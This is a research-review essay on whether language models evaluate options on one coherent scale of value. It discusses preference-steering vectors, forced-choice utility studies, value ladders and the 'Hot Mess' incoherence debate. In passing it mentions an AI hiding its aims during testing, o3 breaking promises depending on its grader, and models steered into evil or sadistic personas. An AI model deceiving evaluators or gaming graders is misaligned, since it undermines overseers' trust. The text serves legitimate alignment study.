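The closest thing to a general evaluator comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues. They had two open models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths, coding, fiction and harmful requests. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each task, then looked for a direction in the model's activity that predicted the utilities. For Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks were on a topic the researchers had left out when finding the direction.

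They then changed the model's choices by adding this "preference vector" to Gemma's activity on the words describing one task and subtracting it on the words describing the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the model chose the first task between 1% and 99% of the time. Using a random direction instead had no effect. The vector also tracked changes in what the model preferred. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher. When the model played an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones, reversing the usual order.

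This is strong evidence that scores cause one model's choices, and fairly good evidence that a single scale covers many topics, but there are important gaps. Similar steering failed on the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. A vector trained on that model's usual character was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to be sadistic. They also found several unrelated directions in the activity that predict preferences, so the vector may not be *the* evaluator. The scores attach to descriptions of tasks, so we don't know whether the model also scores the predicted results of a plan.

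Choices between tasks also don't show that the scale has steady units. Suppose a steering dose of 2 makes writing a poem as attractive as proving a theorem, and a dose of 3 makes proving the theorem as attractive as writing a program. If the units are steady, a dose of 5 should make writing the poem as attractive as writing the program. Gilg and colleagues found that boosting a single harmless task has little effect, perhaps because the model already rates most harmless tasks highly, so this test would need care.

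*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) found a more general signal, but it isn't clearly a utility. The researchers asked a Qwen model whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found a direction in its activity that closely tracked its answers. Shifting the model's activity along this direction also changed how it rated the mood of news headlines. The direction almost perfectly matched the one that separated true from false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. The researchers found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

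A signal that covers both "good" and "true" may actually track agreement. When Lu and colleagues pushed it in the wrong direction, the model made up reasons to fit, such as claiming that "i" comes before "h". Gilg and colleagues' vector also separates true statements from false ones. This matters for the condition about probability, because an agent must judge how likely a result is separately from how good it would be. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning a prize with a utility of 100. The ticket's expected utility is 1, but an agent that raised its estimate of the chance to 5% because the prize was attractive would value the ticket at 5.

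*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that many of the models it examines confuse moral, grammatical and economic value, representing them as correlated. If bad grammar makes a model rate an action as morally worse, the model is using a shared signal for both, not trading morality off against grammar.

Results on pleasure and pain are similarly hard to interpret. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) perfectly distinguished options described as painful from those described as pleasant using a model's earliest layers, and found that the signal correlated with the model's decisions. But the words for pain and pleasure differ, so a layer that represented only the words could produce the same result.

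*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) avoids part of this problem with a method like one used on animals, which may come to prefer a place where they once felt good. The researchers steered a model towards a positive or negative state while it wrote about one of two zones, then switched the steering off and let it choose a zone. The text alone was enough to affect its choice. To test whether the model's hidden state also had an effect, they compared its choice with the one it made after processing the same text from scratch, and concluded that it did. This supports the condition that scores cause choices, but only for one induced feeling and one kind of choice.

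Nobody seems to have found a trained network that uses one evaluator to score the predicted results of plans across many tasks. Researchers have found the clearest planning in networks that play one game, and the broadest value signals in models choosing between descriptions or judging statements. Planning and value signals are both plausible parts of a utility maximiser, but finding them in different networks doesn't show that any network combines them.

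### When nobody can find an evaluator

A failure to find an evaluator is weak evidence that a model lacks one. Even with the Sokoban network, researchers took six years to get from signs of planning to a partial account of the mechanism, and Taufeeque and colleagues still couldn't interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels. A large language model might spread its evaluator over many layers, so that no single direction represents the whole score. The maze network had a much simpler goal, but its 11 cheese channels were only part of what tracked that goal.

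A model might also have an evaluator only while it is reasoning in writing. It could write that one plan costs $50 and saves a day, write down the cost of another, compare the two and act on the result. No single pass through the network would contain the comparison, but the whole process would still predict, score and choose. Arghal and colleagues found that before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned in writing about its next move in the grid, its activity held more information about the layout and about moves several steps ahead. Afterwards, it held more about the immediate move. Researchers who looked at only one of these moments could miss part of the plan.

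The written comparison might not determine the choice, however. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. Inside the network, one set of components had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. A model's written cost-benefit analysis could be equally misleading, like one a manager writes after already deciding to build a factory. If researchers raise a cost in the written reasoning from $50 to $5,000, or far more, and the model still makes the same choice, the calculation probably didn't determine that choice.

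Failing to find a common score would be stronger evidence that none exists if the network were small enough to understand almost completely. Researchers could train such a network to plan in several games that share a limited number of moves, so that it had to trade progress in one game against progress in another. If it made these trade-offs well, and researchers could trace how without finding a common score, they would have an example of planning without one.

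## Do language models choose and act by one scale of value?

Researchers can test whether a language model has a common scale of value, without finding that scale inside the model, by asking it thousands of questions and checking whether a single scale predicts its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models this way in *Utility Engineering*. They concluded that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models become more capable, and that the models increasingly act on them. Studies published in 2026 repeated parts of this work and cast doubt on both conclusions.

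### Fitting a scale to forced choices

The 2025 study used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The model answered each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average from one answer to the next. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

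P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Suppose x averages 1.0, y averages 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose x about 73% of the time. If the gap between the averages were 1.2 instead of 0.6, it should choose x about 88% of the time. The method therefore uses how often a model wavers to measure how far apart two outcomes are.

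Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers estimated utilities from about 9,000 of these pairs and used them to predict choices in other pairs. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

They also tested whether the utility fitted to a gamble matched the gamble's expected utility. This test is demanding because the fitting method does not guarantee a match. The fitted scale comes from how often a model's choice between outcomes changes, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale comes from its preferences among gambles.

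Another test used 20 short scenarios to see whether models value things as a means to an end. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The models' utilities fitted this kind of calculation much better with realistic probabilities than with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

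Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and checked whether its answer was the option with the highest utility. The table shows how each result varied with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Test | Result | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities predict other choices | 92.0% correct for GPT-4o | 0.76 |
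| Gambles have their expected utility | Average error shrinks | −0.87 |
| Means have the value of their likely ends | Average error shrinks | −0.56 |
| Open answers pick the highest utility | Over 60% for the largest models | 0.87 |

All four tests measure what models say they would choose. The only evidence about their thinking comes from decoders that the researchers trained to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The decoder for the smallest Llama model did little better than chance, but the one for the 70-billion-parameter version was nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. These results don't show that the models used the information, because the researchers didn't alter the activity to see whether choices changed. Gilg and colleagues later ran that kind of test on Gemma.

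More capable models may seem more coherent partly because they understand the options better, since a weak model that misreads them will look as if it has inconsistent values. More capable models also ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. A model could learn a stable ranking from what people write and never use it to plan. It could also learn several rankings, and the same network can evidently produce different ones for different characters. When the researchers had a model answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

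One trend points away from coherence. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and more capable models tended to fit such curves better. Suppose a model divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n for a wait of n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which is worth about $982 to it. But it also prefers $1,080 in 13 months, worth about $470, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth about $455. Once the 12 months have passed, it will prefer the $1,000 instead. The researchers didn't observe such a reversal because every choice in the experiment included money now, but a model that always discounted this way from the present would show it.

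### Wording, order and indifference

Answers to forced choices might depend on how the question is phrased. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by translating the prompts into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording them and relabelling the options. They also placed the questions after long records of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

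The order of the options sometimes mattered. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in either order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 choice, and it made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate for many models.

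But the model might have a preferential gap between the car and the money, like the one between the egg and the album. If it is indifferent at $3,000, an extra $100 should make it choose the money. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500, it probably can't rank the car and the money. The averaging records a gap and indifference in the same way, so a good fit doesn't show that a model's preferences satisfy completeness, the axiom Thornley disputes. Such pairs may be rare in GPT-4o, which on average chose the same outcome in 90.3% of its answers to a question.

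### Making an outcome better in steps

A ranking of fixed outcomes may not extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the 2025 study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator could range from one that barely works to an excellent one. After people and another model checked the ladders, 100 remained.

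Each of the seven versions then competed against the same 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with consistent preferences should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often when it improves. If it chooses the fourth version over a kayak 50% of the time and the fifth only 48% of the time, that comparison fails. Each model faced 3,000 such comparisons, and these are the shares that passed for the models tested both with and without reasoning before they answered:

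| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was more coherent than the largest, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of its comparisons, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that training small models on the output of larger ones may make their values more coherent. Three sizes from one family can't establish a general trend between size and coherence. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent but made GLM-4.5 less so.

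The test is strict because a comparison fails if the model's choices dip at any of six steps up the ladder. The average pass rate across the 16 set-ups was 59.5%. If dips were independent, about 8% of steps would have one, since 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61. The ladders also predicted choices well in held-out data. So these models may have mostly ordered values with frequent small errors, which isn't very far from GPT-4o's 92% in the earlier study.

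The test can also be too easy, since a model that ignored the ladder and always chose the kayak would pass every comparison because its choices would never dip. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also unusually flat curves. With reasoning, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any set-up. Its score may partly reflect choices that hardly responded to the changes.

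Still, the failures are hard to blame on the ladders alone. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model can recognise that the fifth version is better than the fourth, yet pick the fourth over a kayak more often than it picks the fifth over one. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that each comparison draws the model's attention to different features, much as a list of possible answers can change what people think a gamble is worth. They add that random noise would affect every subject equally, whereas models without reasoning averaged 68% on ladders about life and species and 38% on those about personal freedom. But the first average comes from only four ladders and the second from only three.

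### Will a model work for what it says it prefers?

Consistent answers would matter more if they predicted what a model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models. The outcomes were either policies or the rescue of people of particular religions or nationalities, or of animals of particular species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the stable rankings reappeared.

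The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, or translations from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been offered.

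If the preferences motivated the models, work done for a preferred outcome should have been better. The judges favoured that work in 51.2% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays made a difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

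The models could have done better, since judges favoured their work in 76.8% of pairs when the researchers told them how important it was to perform well. When the researchers called a model "world-class" instead of "skilled", judges favoured its work in 61.2% of pairs. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse, and judges favoured that work over work with no outcome attached in only 40.5% of pairs.

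An expected-utility maximiser could behave this way if it didn't believe the offer. Suppose better work would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, and the prize is worth 10 units of utility. Extra effort is then worth 1 unit if the model is sure the sponsor exists, but only 0.001 if it thinks the chance is one in a thousand. But disbelief doesn't explain why harmful prizes made the work worse. The models may have been following a trained habit of not helping with anything harmful, which wouldn't depend on whether they thought the sponsor was real.

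Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the forced-choice method doesn't find desires of the kind that motivate animals, which seems right for the preferences and tasks they tested. They also describe an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore influence what a model recommends more than how hard it works.

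A model's beliefs about consequences can greatly affect what it does. For example, how often o3 broke a promise depended on what it believed about its grader. But training had given o3 a reason to care about graders, whereas good translations don't save pandas in ordinary training. A fairer test might use the same method to teach models that sponsors really do pay, then offer the prizes again.

### Do better models fail less consistently?

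A capable AI that pursued the wrong goal would tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. If its failures were scattered, a single wrong goal would be a poor explanation of them. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which people rated more intelligent entities as less coherent, suggested that advanced AI might fail in scattered ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tried to measure this in models. They split a model's error into two parts,

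error = bias² + variance,

and defined its *error-incoherence* as variance ÷ error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. One that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average and has a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 13 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so its incoherence is 0.2.

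For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula for probabilities:

average error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f).

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here f is the set of probabilities a model gives the answers on one attempt, f̄ is a kind of average of f over all attempts, and y gives the right answer probability 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

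The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly less consistent. Changing a setting to let models reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most of them, and averaging several attempts reduced it further.

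Size had mixed effects on consistency. As Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learnt which point to aim for sooner than they learnt to reach it reliably.

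### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that error-incoherence has little to do with whether an AI pursues a goal coherently. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would almost never go wrong, but it would count as extremely incoherent because over 99.9% of its tiny error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments on model size show coherence staying level or improving. In the bowl experiment, the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about capable AI with the wrong goals. An AI that hid its aims during testing could also appear incoherent and harmless.

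A second critic questioned the comparison of long and short attempts. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two answers, while a longer one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that calling the measure "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper and Hägele and colleagues' blog post now use the term "error-incoherence", and in the post they describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. The paper still predicts that failures on harder tasks will come with more incoherent behaviour.

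Another commenter defended the measure. If an AI's abilities carried over to new situations better than its intended goal did, it would competently pursue the wrong goal, and its failures would be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that this hasn't happened. The commenter called this extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems fair.

The measure is even weaker evidence about whether models think by maximising utility. A model answering a science question presumably has the same goal on every attempt, to answer correctly, and only its estimate of which answer is right varies. A planner with one fixed utility function and unreliable predictions would also get a high score. The safety questions are more relevant. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected. This doesn't look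 like a firm preference, though a model that was indifferent, or unsure what the question meant, might do the same.

The survey used "coherence" ambiguously, asking people both whether an entity's behaviour fitted one fixed utility function and whether the entity undermined itself. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that Google is less well coordinated than when it had ten employees, yet far more capable. The commenter therefore wanted separate terms for how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, and for how much the agent can coordinate in total. As an organisation or an AI becomes more capable, it could get worse by the first standard while improving by the second.

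### Are these the right systems to test?

Defenders of the thesis can say that all these experiments studied the wrong kind of system. Byrnes expects AI that works like the brain and thinks language models get most of their cleverness from imitation. A commenter on RobertM's post argued that the link between coherence and the ability to plan doesn't depend on how any existing AI behaves. In the commenter's view, a data centre full of artificial geniuses would have to pursue long, complicated goals coherently to get anything useful done, whether or not they were language models. Others added that AI companies are deliberately training models to stay on track through longer tasks.

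This argument supports coherence within a task much better than it supports a single scale of value across all tasks. For example, a team of geniuses could spend a year designing a reactor without ever deciding how many saved pandas would justify a month's delay.

Excluding language models as a test can also shield the thesis from evidence. If their inconsistency doesn't count against the thesis, then the improvements in consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found can't count in its favour. And if only a superintelligence could provide a fair test, the thesis won't help us prepare for one. The commenter who described the data centre of geniuses also suggested reading the Hot Mess paper charitably, as an attempt to test whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable. Some critics say that alignment researchers have assumed they do without enough justification.

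The models in these experiments are behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results may not hold even for current systems. But a defender of the utility-maximising view who thinks these models are the wrong kind to test can say which difference from advanced AI matters and predict what will happen as it shrinks. If imitation causes the inconsistency, models should become more consistent across tasks as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of one model from different stages of training.

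The ladder experiment includes a rough comparison of this type. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed 10.1% of its comparisons, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. But the researchers scored the unfinished model by its exact probabilities, which can show small dips that repeated answers would miss. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the unfinished model did as well as the finished one.
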